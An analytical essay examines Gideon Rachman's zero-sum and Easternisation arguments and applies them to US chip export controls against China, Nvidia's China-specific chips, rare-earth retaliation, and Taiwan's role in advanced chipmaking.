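# Gideon Rachman on AI and the US–China technology rivalry

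## Rachman's two frameworks: zero-sum politics and the rise of Asia

Gideon Rachman, a British journalist, has been the chief foreign affairs commentator of the Financial Times since 2006. Before that he spent fifteen years at The Economist, including time as its Bangkok correspondent and later as its Asia editor. He writes a weekly column on international politics and hosts a weekly podcast, The Rachman Review, which his publisher Penguin lists as international podcast of the year at the 2025 Political Podcast Awards. His books are *Zero-Sum World* (2010), *Easternisation* (2016), *The Age of the Strongman* (2022) and *War Is Interested in You* (2026). He mostly treats AI and the chips it runs on as parts of a contest for power between the United States and China. He developed his view of that contest in *Zero-Sum World* and *Easternisation*, years before ChatGPT was released.

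### Zero-Sum World

*Zero-Sum World* appeared in Britain in 2010, and Simon & Schuster published it in the United States the next year as *Zero-Sum Future*. Rachman wanted to know how the 2008 financial crisis would affect relations between states. More than half of the book is history, because he thinks readers can understand the damage only if they know what had worked before.

Rachman starts his account in December 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy. In the prologue to *Nullsummenwelt*, the German edition of his book, he grants that Americans would rather start with the fall of the Berlin Wall or the attacks of September 11, but he sees both as part of a larger story, the creation of a single world economy. He calls the years from 1978 to 1991 the "Age of Transformation". In that period Thatcher and Reagan turned to free markets, Latin America's dictatorships fell,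 and in 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed and India opened its economy. The "Age of Optimism" followed and ended with the fall of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Rachman calls the period since then the "Age of Anxiety".

At a discussion of the book in Washington, transcribed as Brookings' *Zero-Sum Future* (2011), Rachman explained how all the big powers could gain at once in the middle period. China got over the shock of Tiananmen and grew at 9 to 10 per cent a year. India shook off its reputation for slow growth, and the European Union more than doubled its membership and created the euro. The United States had won the Cold War, seen the Japanese challenge fade and enjoyed a technology boom.

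The American part is the most important to the argument. A country in that mood could watch China grow without much alarm, especially because its leaders expected trade to make China freer. Rachman describes this hope by calling globalisation the West's Trojan horse in China. The win-win world therefore depended on a forecast about Chinese politics as well as on growth. An edited extract from the book, Rachman's *Zero-Sum World* (2012), lists five beliefs behind the American mood: democracy was spreading, markets had beaten the state, technology drove prosperity and freedom, a world of capitalist democracies would be peaceful, and the American military could defeat anybody if necessary.

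By early 2010, after the financial crash, American unemployment stood at ten per cent, while China had recovered much faster than the West. Mainstream economists such as Paul Krugman and Fred Bergsten blamed China's currency policy for American job losses. China had also grown rich without becoming democratic, and Rachman thought it quite conceivable that it would still be a one-party state when its economy overtook America's, which The Economist then projected would happen in 2019. Two weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Beijing academic Pan Wei told him that within 20 years the Chinese would look Americans "straight in the eye as equals".

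Rachman therefore expected bodies such as the G20 to tend to deadlock, since no country was strong enough to impose a settlement as the United States had done at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. He also thought anger at China might push Washington into protectionism. That would feed Beijing's suspicion that America wanted to block its rise, and relations would get still worse. He felt that events soon proved him right. In his later foreword, in Perlego's *Zero-Sum World*, he cites China's quarrel with Japan over a fishing boat in 2010 and the first flight of a Chinese stealth fighter during a visit by the American defence secretary. These events are good evidence of rivalry, but whether they are evidence of a zero-sum world depends on what "zero-sum" means.

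### What "zero-sum" means

A situation is zero-sum when one side gains exactly what the other loses. In an illustration that is not Rachman's, country A starts with an income of 100 and country B with 60.

| | A | B | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 160 | 40 |
| B takes 10 from A | 90 | 70 | 160 | 20 |
| A and B trade, and B gains more | 104 | 70 | 174 | 34 |

Only the second row is zero-sum. In the third, both countries are richer, and a government that cares about its citizens' income should take the deal. But if A's government cares about its lead over B, it scores the deal at minus 6, because the lead shrinks by 6. By the same measure, B scores it at plus 6. These two scores add up to zero for any deal, so competition over the lead is zero-sum even when both countries gain wealth. A government that cares only about its lead would give up its own gain of 4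 to deny B a gain of 10.

Much of what Rachman calls zero-sum logic is of this second kind. In the extract he writes that one country's gain "looks like another's loss", which describes how gains are perceived. In the prologue he explains that climate talks failed because the United States, China and the EU each feared that cutting back first would raise the relative power of rivals. A stable climate is good for all of them, so the talks were zero-sum only in that each judged the outcome by its power relative to the others. Rachman does not recommend judging outcomes this way. Asked at Brookings about America's trade with China, he said he personally thought it remained largely beneficial.

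A review of *Zero-Sum Future* in the *Yale Review of International Studies* found that Rachman used "zero-sum" as a catch-all for rivalry and failures of collective action, and left it unclear whether US–China relations really were zero-sum or only felt that way to the leaders. The criticism is fair, but it weakens his argument less than it seems to, because much the same conflict follows if both governments act on the feeling. The distinction still affects the remedy, since leaders can in principle correct a mistaken belief but have to manage a real conflict of interest.

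Justin Vaïsse, a historian on the Brookings panel, disputed the forecast itself. He argued that the world economy was still growing, and that predictions of fixed limits in the 1970s had been followed by what Rachman himself called the ages of transformation and optimism. Germany had stayed in the euro even though a narrow view of its interests might have favoured leaving. Vaïsse suspected that international relations were still win-win but that China was exploiting the system. Another panellist, Kemal Derviş, doubted that Western growth had slowed much. He put more weight on inequality within rich countries. The top 1 per cent of Americans had increased their share of income from 8 to 24 per cent, and voters whose own pay has stalled are easily persuaded to blame foreigners.

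Rachman conceded the point about inequality. On growth, he answered that the American recovery depended on budget deficits of 10 to 11 per cent, which could not last. His reply on technology is the most relevant to AI. He said that people who see the world through technology tend to be optimists, while people who think about great powers tend to be pessimists. He accepted that some unforeseen invention would probably solve the world's difficulties in the long run, as had happened before, but said that counting on it reminded him of the Dickens character who is always sure that something will turn up.

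Anand Datla, in International Affairs Review's *Book Review* (2011), could not decide whether 2008 had opened a new era or history was repeating itself. Rachman gave a partial answer at Brookings, where someone asked whether China was just the latest scare after the Soviet Union and Japan. The Soviet economy never competed on world markets, he said, and Japan had too few people ever to be number one; China had neither weakness. In *Zero-Sum World, By Gideon Rachman* (2010), a mostly admiring review, the Labour politician Denis MacShane complained that Rachman's history leaves out the trade unions that helped to bring down authoritarian governments in Poland, South Africa, Brazil and South Korea. That is a real gap in a book about leaders and ideas, but it does not affect the book's argument about great powers.

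### Easternisation

The comparison with Japan anticipates the second book. In *Easternization*, an interview for the Asian Review of Books, Nicholas Gordon asked Rachman to sum up the book, and he replied that about 500 years of Western domination were coming to an end. He dates the start of that domination to the voyages of Columbus and Vasco da Gama. The American century continued it, and so in a sense did the Cold War, since the Soviet Union was also a European power. Rachman calls the reversal Easternisation, in which wealth shifts from the West to Asia and political power follows.

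The first link between the two is population. Rachman told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's interview series, that China and India each have over a billion people, so either needs only about a quarter of America's income per head to have the world's largest economy. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund reported that China had the largest economy measured by purchasing power, which adjusts for what money buys in each country. At market exchange rates the United States is still ahead, and the projection for 2019 was wrong.

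ArtReview's *Easternisation* (2016) summarizes the book's premise as a chain from population to economic might to military clout. When Rachman himself explains it, he talks at least as much about markets. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, published as Rachman and Myers's *Easternization* (2017), he said that Beijing called in Singapore's ambassador after Singapore welcomed a court ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. Singapore then found that military equipment it was shipping through Hong Kong had been impounded. Brazil's foreign minister had told him that Brazil no longer looked first to Washington, because China was its biggest market. Rachman told Gordon that China is unusually blunt about turning investment on and off according to how a government behaves.

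Perceptions of power matter too. Rachman was in Washington the week Barack Obama declined to enforce his "red line" against chemical weapons in Syria, and thought it only a bit of an embarrassment. For the next couple of years, he kept meeting people around the world who took it as a sign that American power was weakening. He says this logic is childish, but he thinks governments act on it.

Rachman's account of the US–China rivalry centres on a change of style in Beijing. Deng's maxim, usually shortened to "hide and bide", was to avoid alarming anyone while China grew. Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, dropped it, and China began to build up reefs in the South China Sea and put military installations on them. About half of the world's merchandise traffic passes through that sea, and the United States has been the dominant power in the Pacific since 1945. Obama said in Tokyo that the American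 security treaty with Japan covered islands that China claims. Rachman still thinks neither war nor an American withdrawal is the most likely outcome. Both sides understand nuclear weapons, and he expects power to shift gradually towards China without any decisive moment. He said in the Rachman and Myers talk that who "wins" will depend on how the other countries respond.

Rachman thinks the West will keep some advantages. He says most firmly that Americans, and to a lesser extent Europeans, will stay richer per head for a long time, and that people in Asia will still want to live as they do. He is less sure about the alliances. Most of Asia's middle powers would like the United States to stay as a counterweight to China, but they doubt that it will, so they hedge.

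The Carnegie Endowment (2016) review called the title catchy but noted that many would deny the trend it describes, because "the East" offers no rival idea to "the West" and because Asia is re-emerging. China and India were the world's largest economies at the turn of the nineteenth century. Rachman agrees with a good part of this. He told Gordon that there is no single East and that China's rise may threaten India and Japan more than it threatens America, but added that Europeans also fought one another during their centuries of dominance. Asia's re-emergence still shifts power away from the West, and Xi himself describes China's rise as a national rejuvenation after a bad couple of centuries.

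A more basic objection is that the shift is not happening. According to Rachman, Jessica Mathews, who reviewed him in the New York Review of Books, held that Western dominance would continue. He called this a characteristic Western reaction, a kind of denial. That reply is weak because it suggests why an American might not want to believe him but doesn't address whether she was right.

When a member of the Carnegie Council audience raised the one-child policy, Rachman said that China's ageing was the one question he had not settled in his own mind. China's population has been falling since 2022, so this doubt matters more now. He also warned against reading his book as a law of history. He said he expected a political or economic crisis in China at some point, but did not expect it to stop the country's rise, any more than the Civil War stopped America's.

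### What the books imply for a technology contest

Training a large AI model and serving it to millions of users both require an enormous number of simple calculations done at the same time, so developers need very large quantities of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines whose most advanced versions come only from the Dutch company ASML.

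Neither book is about AI, so any expectation about it drawn from them here is an interpretation. In the five beliefs of the Age of Optimism, technology was a force that drew countries together, but advanced chips have become something countries withhold from rivals.

If zero-sum logic governs the rivalry, each side would judge a sale or an agreement by how it changes its position relative to the other. Washington would accept lost revenue to slow China down, as it does when it imposes export controls, and Beijing would take every restriction as proof that America means to keep it down. Common rules on AI would be hard to reach, because whichever side slowed first might fall behind. This view would be weakened if an American government knowingly sold China the best chips for the money, or if both governments kept to an agreement that left one of them further behind.

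*Easternisation* is more relevant to the question of who comes out ahead. If its argument is right, a country with China's market and money should close a technical gap even against resistance, and the countries in between, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, should matter as much as the two rivals and should hedge. The thesis would be weakened if America and its allies kept lasting control of one indispensable technology, because economic size would have failed to turn into power in a field that both governments care about a great deal. The two books also have conflicting implications for policy. A government that cares only about its lead would accept a good deal of lost trade to hold China back, but if China is going to catch up anyway, the same policy would delay that for a while and lose some goodwill.

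## Chip export controls and whether the West should want China to fail

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration set out to hold China back in advanced chips, accepting that this would mean lost sales. Until then Washington had mostly targeted individual firms. Rodrik (2022), a Harvard economist who disliked the new policy, noted that Donald Trump had targeted companies such as the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei, and that Joe Biden had gone much further.

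American companies now needed a licence to sell chips above a certain performance level to any Chinese customer, and they could expect to be refused. They also needed a licence to sell tools for making advanced chips in China. According to Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser to Biden, the rules also barred American citizens, green-card holders and companies from helping Chinese firms make such chips without a licence. American engineers at Chinese chipmakers therefore had to get permission or stop work.

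The controls also reach foreign companies. The political scientists Farrell and Newman explain in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (2023) that the rule covers any manufacturer using specified American software or technology. Every leading chip factory does, so Taiwan's TSMC can't freely make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer.

Much of the later argument is about where the performance threshold lies. In 2022 officials scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. They restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. That speed mattered because the thousands of chips that train a large model constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, does 312 trillion operations a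 second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold.

Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan write in *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* that the controls aim to prevent China from enhancing its AI and military capabilities. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had set out a broader, zero-sum goal in a speech three weeks before the rules came out. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

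Rachman commented on the controls within a few weeks, and he worried about their effect on America's allies. In *Xi Jinping's China and the rise of the 'global west'* (2022), he used "global west" for the rich democracies with close security ties to Washington, including Japan and Australia. He thought these countries increasingly feared that China would control the technologies of the future. He did not say in that column that the new restrictions were wrong, but he called them "ferocious" and expected them to cause serious trouble for big technology firms in South Korea, Japan and Europe. He thought that to keep the alliance together, Washington would have to persuade its partners that their darkest fears about Russia and China were justified.

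### The January 2023 column

Rachman took up the broader question on 2 January 2023, in a Financial Times column headlined "Stopping China's growth cannot be a goal for the West". The Chinese commentator Zhu retells its opening scene in *The Two Courses of Action for U.S.-China Competition*. At a conference in New York, Western policymakers and commentators were looking at a forecast that listed a sharp fall in Chinese growth among the main risks for the year. One of them asked why this counted as a risk if it was what they wanted.

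The West had reasons to want China to fail. Biden had said several times that he would go to war to defend Taiwan, the EU called China a systemic rival, and Britain was debating whether to call it a threat. A commentator in The Japan Times (2023), discussing Rachman's column, described how the argument applies to technology. If leadership in new technology brings leadership of the world economy, and that brings political influence, governments should do everything possible to win, and it makes sense to hold rivals down.

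Rachman gave a practical and a moral reason why the West should not want China to fail. The practical reason is that China's economy is so large that wishing for a recession there is close to wishing for a global one. Lo, a columnist at the South China Morning Post, quotes the moral reason in *West just cannot decide whether it actually wants China to fail*. Rachman asked his readers whether they could really wish a loss of income on a country of over 1.4 billion people, many of whom have little to begin with, or on the people in Africa and the Americas whose countries depend on Chinese demand and investment.

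He suggested policymakers ask instead how to manage China's continuing rise. He concluded that the United States and the EU should make clear to themselves and others that they are not trying to stop China from becoming richer. Their goal should be to stop it from using its growing wealth to threaten its neighbours or intimidate its trading partners.

Rachman rejects zero-sum thinking about wealth here, which fits his 2011 remark that trade with China was still largely good for America. This view is harder to reconcile with *Easternisation*, which argues that political power follows wealth. If that is right, a richer China will have more means of intimidating people, whatever the West says its goals are. The West can't accept China's growing wealth and also oppose intimidation unless it has some other way of preventing it, most obviously alliances and military deterrence. Rachman's conclusion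 is defensible, but it depends mostly on those.

Chinese state media replied within days. *How to view China's growing wealth tests rationality of elites* (Global Times, 2023) accepted the point about recession and found the conclusion sensible on its face, but denied that the West had the moral standing to judge how China uses its money. In the same article, Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, said that the West understands only interests and power, so China should build up its strength. Lo thought the honest Western answer to Rachman's moral question was yes, citing the damage sanctions had done in Iraq and Iran.

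Veening (2023), who heads an environmental institute in The Hague, doubted that anyone should want China's kind of growth, because it runs largely on coal at home and destructive mining abroad. His objection is serious, but it is an argument for cleaner growth, which a ban on AI chips does very little to bring about.

### Drawing the line for chips

In April 2023 the Biden administration described its policy in terms close to Rachman's. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, said that America had no reason to fear healthy economic competition, and Sullivan said that the export controls would stay narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance. Chan, Harburg and Mahbubani quote both statements in *America Can't Stop China's Rise* (2023), but they had little doubt that Washington had in fact decided to slow China's economic rise, above all in technology.

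Both descriptions can be true, because the same chip has military and civilian uses. A cluster of A100s can help design a weapon or a drug, and the seller cannot reliably know which. Rachman's FT colleague Edward Luce wrote in *China is right about US containment* (2023) that denying such chips to China's army also limits China's economic development. The South China Morning Post columnist David Dodwell wrote in *US efforts to control chips industry will put Taiwan at risk* (2023) that powerful processors are now in smartphones, dishwashers, drones and rockets. Security officials, he added, find it almost impossible to tell ordinary consumer goods from devices that could endanger the United States.

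The dishwasher example is the weaker half of that argument. The 2022 rule sorts chips by performance, so nobody has to work out what each chip is for, and a dishwasher's processor is far below the threshold. Luce's point still holds, though, because the chips above the threshold are the ones civilian AI developers want most.

A threshold also gives manufacturers something to design around, as Nvidia's products for China show. The scores below use the 2022 formula.

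| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | American treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from August 2022 by a government letter to Nvidia, then by the general rule of October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed at first, restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed under the 2023 rules, blocked in April 2025, allowed again that July |
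| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted until Trump's decision of December 2025 |

The A800 was an A100 with slower links. Officials responded in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed and adding stricter limits, one of which began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then produced the H20, which scores 2,368, just under that limit. The score measures raw calculation, but inference, or running a model after training, depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory is very fast. Phenomenal World (2025), an online journal of political economy, judged the H20 extremely valuable because of this strength in inference, although it was not among the best chips overall.

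Rachman's principle concerns what the West is trying to do, so none of this refutes it. A government can sincerely aim at the Chinese army and still hurt Chinese hospitals and carmakers. But Beijing has to guess at the aim from the effects, and Xi Jinping has accused the United States of a campaign to encircle, suppress and contain China. Sullivan's remark about the largest possible lead probably reinforced that suspicion. To follow Rachman's advice and make its goal clear, Washington would need to say which powerful chips it is happy for China to have, and why.

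### Whether the controls work

Dodwell was glad that Rachman had asked whether the West wants China to fail, especially because he usually finds Rachman a reliable source of paranoia about China. He quoted Rachman's conclusion with approval, but added that quite a few countries, some of them close American allies, wish the United States would also threaten and intimidate others less. He was much more hostile to the export controls, calling the attempt to contain China's technology foolhardy and likely to backfire. He thought it would put Taiwan at risk, because the island's dominance in chipmaking already makes it vulnerable.

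Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, explains in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* how the controls might backfire. Chinese firms that can't count on Nvidia have to buy from local suppliers, who gain revenue, experience and customers who tolerate early faults. Eventually America faces the competitor it was trying to prevent. Mueller also thinks that restrictions on computing power can't stay effective unless they spread to more and more of the digital economy. He points to the $47 billion state chip fund Beijing launched in May 2024.

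The economist George Magnus disputes that the controls caused China's push to build its own chip industry. In Engelsberg Ideas' *How the Nvidia saga hurts China* (2026), he argues that they merely underline decisions Beijing had already made. China has wanted to lead in chips since the 1990s, he writes, and has already spent over $150 billion on it, but remains in second place. This is the best argument for the controls, because if China will build its own industry whatever America does, selling it chips will not keep it dependent for long, and withholding them will at least slow it down.

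The fund that Mueller mentions, the third of its kind, does not settle the matter. The first dates from 2014, long before the controls, which supports Magnus's view, but each fund has been larger than the last, as Mueller would expect. Events after Washington relaxed its policy are stronger evidence.

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and let them resume in July, after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied personally. According to Phenomenal World, Huang argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips. That September, Beijing told its technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips. If American restrictions had been the main reason China was developing its own chips, an offer to sell should have slowed that effort. Instead, the Chinese government intervened to sustain it. This evidence is imperfect,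 because three years of controls had already taught Beijing that Washington could cut off supply at any time. Even so, the controls probably sped up a programme they had not started, and gave Chinese companies, many of which preferred Nvidia, a reason to go along with it.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, with nearly seven times the H20's score, to approved Chinese customers, and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department set formal conditions in January 2026. Magnus says the aim is to keep Chinese firms hooked on important American chips but not the best ones, and he calls the hope naive. Huang argued for selling and the hawks for refusing, but both rested their case on keeping China behind. The sale was therefore less of a retreat from zero-sum logic than it looks, although the government's cut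 does suggest that money mattered.

American chipmakers also argue that they need Chinese customers to pay for factories at home. Huang said in 2023 that without China the industry would need a third less capacity and America would be "swimming in fabs", meaning chip factories. But according to an article on the website of American Compass, a conservative think-tank, the point of building those factories is to supply Americans, who import all their advanced chips. That is a fair reply about factories, but it doesn't address the loss of profits that would have paid for research.

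Whether the controls have worked depends on which aim they are judged by. China is still behind in making chips. But the controls were supposed to hold back its AI, and Magnus himself calls China a feisty competitor and sometimes a pace-setter in AI models. The arguments over DeepSeek are largely about how it built competitive models on restricted hardware. Defenders of the controls can reply that China would be further ahead with unlimited chips, which is probably true but very hard to measure.

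Washington was tightening the controls again by late 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) recounts how Huang resigned on 12 November in a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's business with China. He was back in the job 11 days later. Magnus had expected the scandal to bring stricter controls, and Mueller, writing after Huang's return, found that Washington was still tightening them.

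### Rare earths

China can reply with its own restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and much else. China refines around 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers abroad soon had to halt production lines. In October it announced rules for goods made in other countries with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This closely resembles the American method that Farrell and Newman describe, in which a government controls foreign factories through an input they cannot easily replace.

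Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of that month. Beijing suspended the October rules for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. The truce made it harder to believe American officials' long-standing claim that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to bargaining. A year later, Magnus listed access to rare earths among the subjects for Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen. In *It's time the West genuinely accepted China's global ascent*, Wang and Doss count rare earths among the things that now let China retaliate against the West as well as say no to it.

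Cutting off a customer's magnets to win a trade dispute comes close to the intimidation of trading partners that Rachman wrote about, although Beijing can answer that Washington did it first with chips. Chip controls don't protect against such cutoffs and may invite them. The more useful defence is to build supply chains mainly among friendly democracies, an approach that Rachman described in his 2022 "global west" column and Yellen called "friendshoring". For rare earths, that means new mines and refineries, which take years to build.

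## Taiwan and control of the world's advanced chips

Supply chains for advanced chips are even harder to rebuild, because most of the factories stand on an island that China claims. The losing side in China's civil war retreated to Taiwan in 1949, and the island has governed itself ever since. The United States sells it weapons but does not recognise it as a state. Washington also declines to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. It hopes this uncertainty will deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence.

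Joe Biden departed from this policy four times by saying that America would defend the island. After the third time, in May 2022, his officials insisted that nothing had changed. Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, replied in *Are Americans Prepared To Fight A Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (2022) that China was not fooled.

In April 2023 Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met the Speaker of the US House of Representatives in California. China then simulated bombing raids on Taiwan while its navy encircled the island. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told Politico on his way home from China that the great risk for Europe was to get "caught up in crises that are not ours". Rachman disagreed with both Bandow and Macron in his column "Why Taiwan matters to the world", which also ran under the headline *Why Biden's pledge to defend Taiwan makes sense* (2023).

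### Three reasons to defend Taiwan

Rachman's first reason for caring about Taiwan is political freedom. The Chinese Communist Party holds that one-party rule suits China and that liberal democracy would be a disaster there. Taiwan, a prosperous democracy with a largely Chinese culture, is a counterexample. Beijing has already crushed hopes of democracy in Hong Kong, and if it did the same in Taiwan, autocracy would be firmly established across the whole Chinese-speaking world. That is a good reason to care about Taiwan, but not enough to justify a promise to fight. No Western government considered fighting for Hong Kong, though that case was different because China already had sovereignty there.

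His second argument is about the balance of power. Japan, South Korea and Australia rely to some extent on American protection. If China took Taiwan by force, or pressured it into an unwanted union, Rachman expects most countries in the region to accommodate Beijing and be careful what they say. He adds that the Indo-Pacific has around two-thirds of the world's people and output, so dominating it would put China well on the way to displacing America as the most powerful nation. The balance of power is also his answer to Macron, because Europe depends on American power to face down Russia.

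The figure for output is about right only if the region includes the United States. Without it, the share is between a third and a half, depending on the measure. Japan and Australia might also respond by arming themselves more heavily, as both have been doing. These points make the danger smaller than Rachman suggests, but the shift of power would still be very large.

Rachman grants that "hegemony" may mean little to ordinary people, so his third argument is about living standards. By his figures, Taiwan makes more than 60 per cent of all semiconductors and roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced, and he points out that phones, cars and industrial machinery depend on Taiwanese chips. An invasion could destroy the factories. If they survived and China controlled them, Beijing would have a "chokehold over the world economy".

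### Could China use the factories?

The 60 per cent figure is roughly Taiwan's share of the foundry business, in which a company makes chips that other firms have designed. Its share of all chipmaking capacity is closer to a fifth, because Samsung, Intel and others make their own chips. The 90 per cent figure is sounder. An industry estimate for 2019 gave Taiwan 92 per cent of the capacity for the smallest logic chips, which do calculations, and South Korea the rest. Of Rachman's three examples, only phones depend heavily on the kind of chip that Taiwan dominates, since cars and industrial machinery mostly use older types that many countries make.

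A war would plausibly wreck the factories, since even a short power cut can spoil the chips in production. It is more doubtful that Beijing would gain a chokehold, because it would need to keep the factories running to have chips to sell or withhold.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. TSMC prints its finest circuits with ASML's machines, which need regular servicing and spare parts from abroad. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable the machines remotely. Many of the other tools are American or Japanese, and Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals. Customers such as Nvidia and Apple provide the chip designs, which their engineers create with mostly American software. Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an attack, but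 the experience of China's own chipmakers supports his claim. They lag partly because they can't buy ASML's best machines.

A captured factory would still have some value. Chinese engineers could study the equipment, and some of TSMC's staff might work for the new owners. The older production lines would be easier to keep running with Chinese parts. But for the rest of the world, capture would probably affect the supply of the most advanced chips in much the same way as destruction.

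The chokehold is most plausible if China gains control of Taiwan without a war. Rachman mentions that China might strong-arm Taiwan into a political union, but he doesn't connect this with the chips. After such a union, the factories would be intact and the staff still at work. Western governments could cut off tools and materials, but many would hesitate because they would lose their own supply of chips. Beijing could then tighten its control gradually.

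China could also blockade the island. In *Trump, Xi and the danger for Taiwan* (2025), written just before the two presidents met in South Korea that October, Rachman thinks an invasion would be very difficult and says many analysts therefore consider a naval blockade more likely. By some estimates Taiwan could run out of natural gas within ten days, although the Taiwanese believe they could hold out for six months with rationing.

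Chip production would probably suffer early in a blockade. Gas-fired power stations generate nearly half of Taiwan's electricity and TSMC uses close to a tenth of the total, so a government rationing power would have to choose between factories and homes. Finished chips are light enough to leave by air, but many of the chemicals needed to make them arrive by sea.

### AI and the silicon shield

Rachman's 2023 column does not mention AI. When it was published, ChatGPT was less than five months old and phones still brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, phones brought in 21 per cent, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other processors, brought in 68 per cent. Zheng Xutong (2026), in Yicai's *TSMC's quarterly net profit hits a record high*, also quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that almost every AI company works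 with TSMC.

This makes the economic argument stronger than it was when Rachman wrote. If production stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but companies could not build many new ones or replace worn-out chips. American companies would also lose more than Chinese ones, because they buy most of the best AI chips, while export controls already keep many of those chips out of China.

That matters for the idea of the "silicon shield", which holds that chips protect Taiwan. They might do so because China needs them and would not risk losing them, or because America needs them and would step in. The export controls weaken China's reason for restraint. China still buys many less powerful chips from Taiwan, so a war would hurt it badly. But a Chinese leader who judged everything by the gap with America, the kind of thinking *Zero-Sum World* describes, might see some benefit in the loss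 of factories that mainly serve American AI companies.

Others reply that the chips make Taiwan a target, which is close to Dodwell's warning about the island's vulnerability. The simplest version of this argument, that China would invade to seize the factories, is weak because China probably could not run the best ones and its claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC. The more serious danger is that the factories make Taiwan more important to both governments, but neither has a safe way to secure them.

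In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), the American defence analyst Lyle Goldstein argues that protecting TSMC's factories in Taiwan cannot justify going to war with China, and that the company's investment in Arizona may come to look like a large bribe for American protection. But the investment could just as easily weaken America's reason to protect Taiwan, because the more advanced chips America makes at home, the less it needs the island.

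Taiwan's chip industry has brought it resentment as well as protection. In his 2025 column, Rachman quotes Donald Trump's complaint that the Taiwanese "stole our chip business" and now want America to defend them. Trump put 20 per cent tariffs on Taiwan and pressed TSMC to move production to the United States. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the deal provides for $250 billion of direct investment in America by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to move more of the supply chain there.

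TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, and the Commerce Department expects a total of 12 factories and packaging plants. The market researcher TrendForce says the first factory has been making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with as few defects as in Taiwan. The second will use newer 3-nanometre technology. Zhang Yaqi (2026) reports in *TSMC earnings call* that TSMC has brought the second factory's start forward to the third quarter of 2027 and is considering Texas for further plants.

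Even so, Taiwan will remain the centre of production for years. Wei said that Arizona will have around 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once the planned factories are complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. If TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, as Rachman wrote in 2025, and keeps the other 70 per cent of that production in Taiwan, the island would still make 63 per cent of the world total (0.9 × 0.7).

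TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips and bring it into mass production. AI processors also have to go through a packaging plant, which joins them to their memory chips, and in July 2026 TSMC was still preparing to build its first such plant in Arizona. All this supports Rachman's view that nobody can move the company and its suppliers wholesale to America.

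### Is Taiwan worth a war?

Rachman quotes Bandow's complaint that most American policymakers are willing to "risk national suicide" for Taiwan. In that article, which is excerpted in American Moment's *Are Americans Willing to Die for Taiwan*, Bandow accepts that in a just world the Taiwanese would decide their own future. But he points out that nearly every state resists secession, and he doubts that military threats will make Beijing give up its claim.

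Bandow makes his fullest recent case in *Thinking Twice about That US-China Superwar* (2026). He argues that Taiwan, about 100 miles from China and over 6,000 from the American mainland, matters far more to the Chinese than to Americans. A war would probably spread to bases in China and perhaps to Hawaii, and it could turn nuclear. Even if China lost, it could rearm and try again. If China blockaded Taiwan, America might have to fire first. Bandow would instead sell Taiwan anti-ship missiles, organise the threat of sanctions, and consider letting friendly Asian countries acquire nuclear weapons.

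Rachman replies to Bandow that losing Taiwan would do great harm well beyond the island, and that preparing for war is sometimes the way to keep the peace. He is convincing about the harm, because a country can suffer badly without an attack on its territory. Bandow says Taiwan does not matter at all for America's direct defence, but his 2026 article does not discuss chips. However, Rachman doesn't compare the harm of losing Taiwan with the damage a nuclear war would do, or show that a promise to fight would prevent one.

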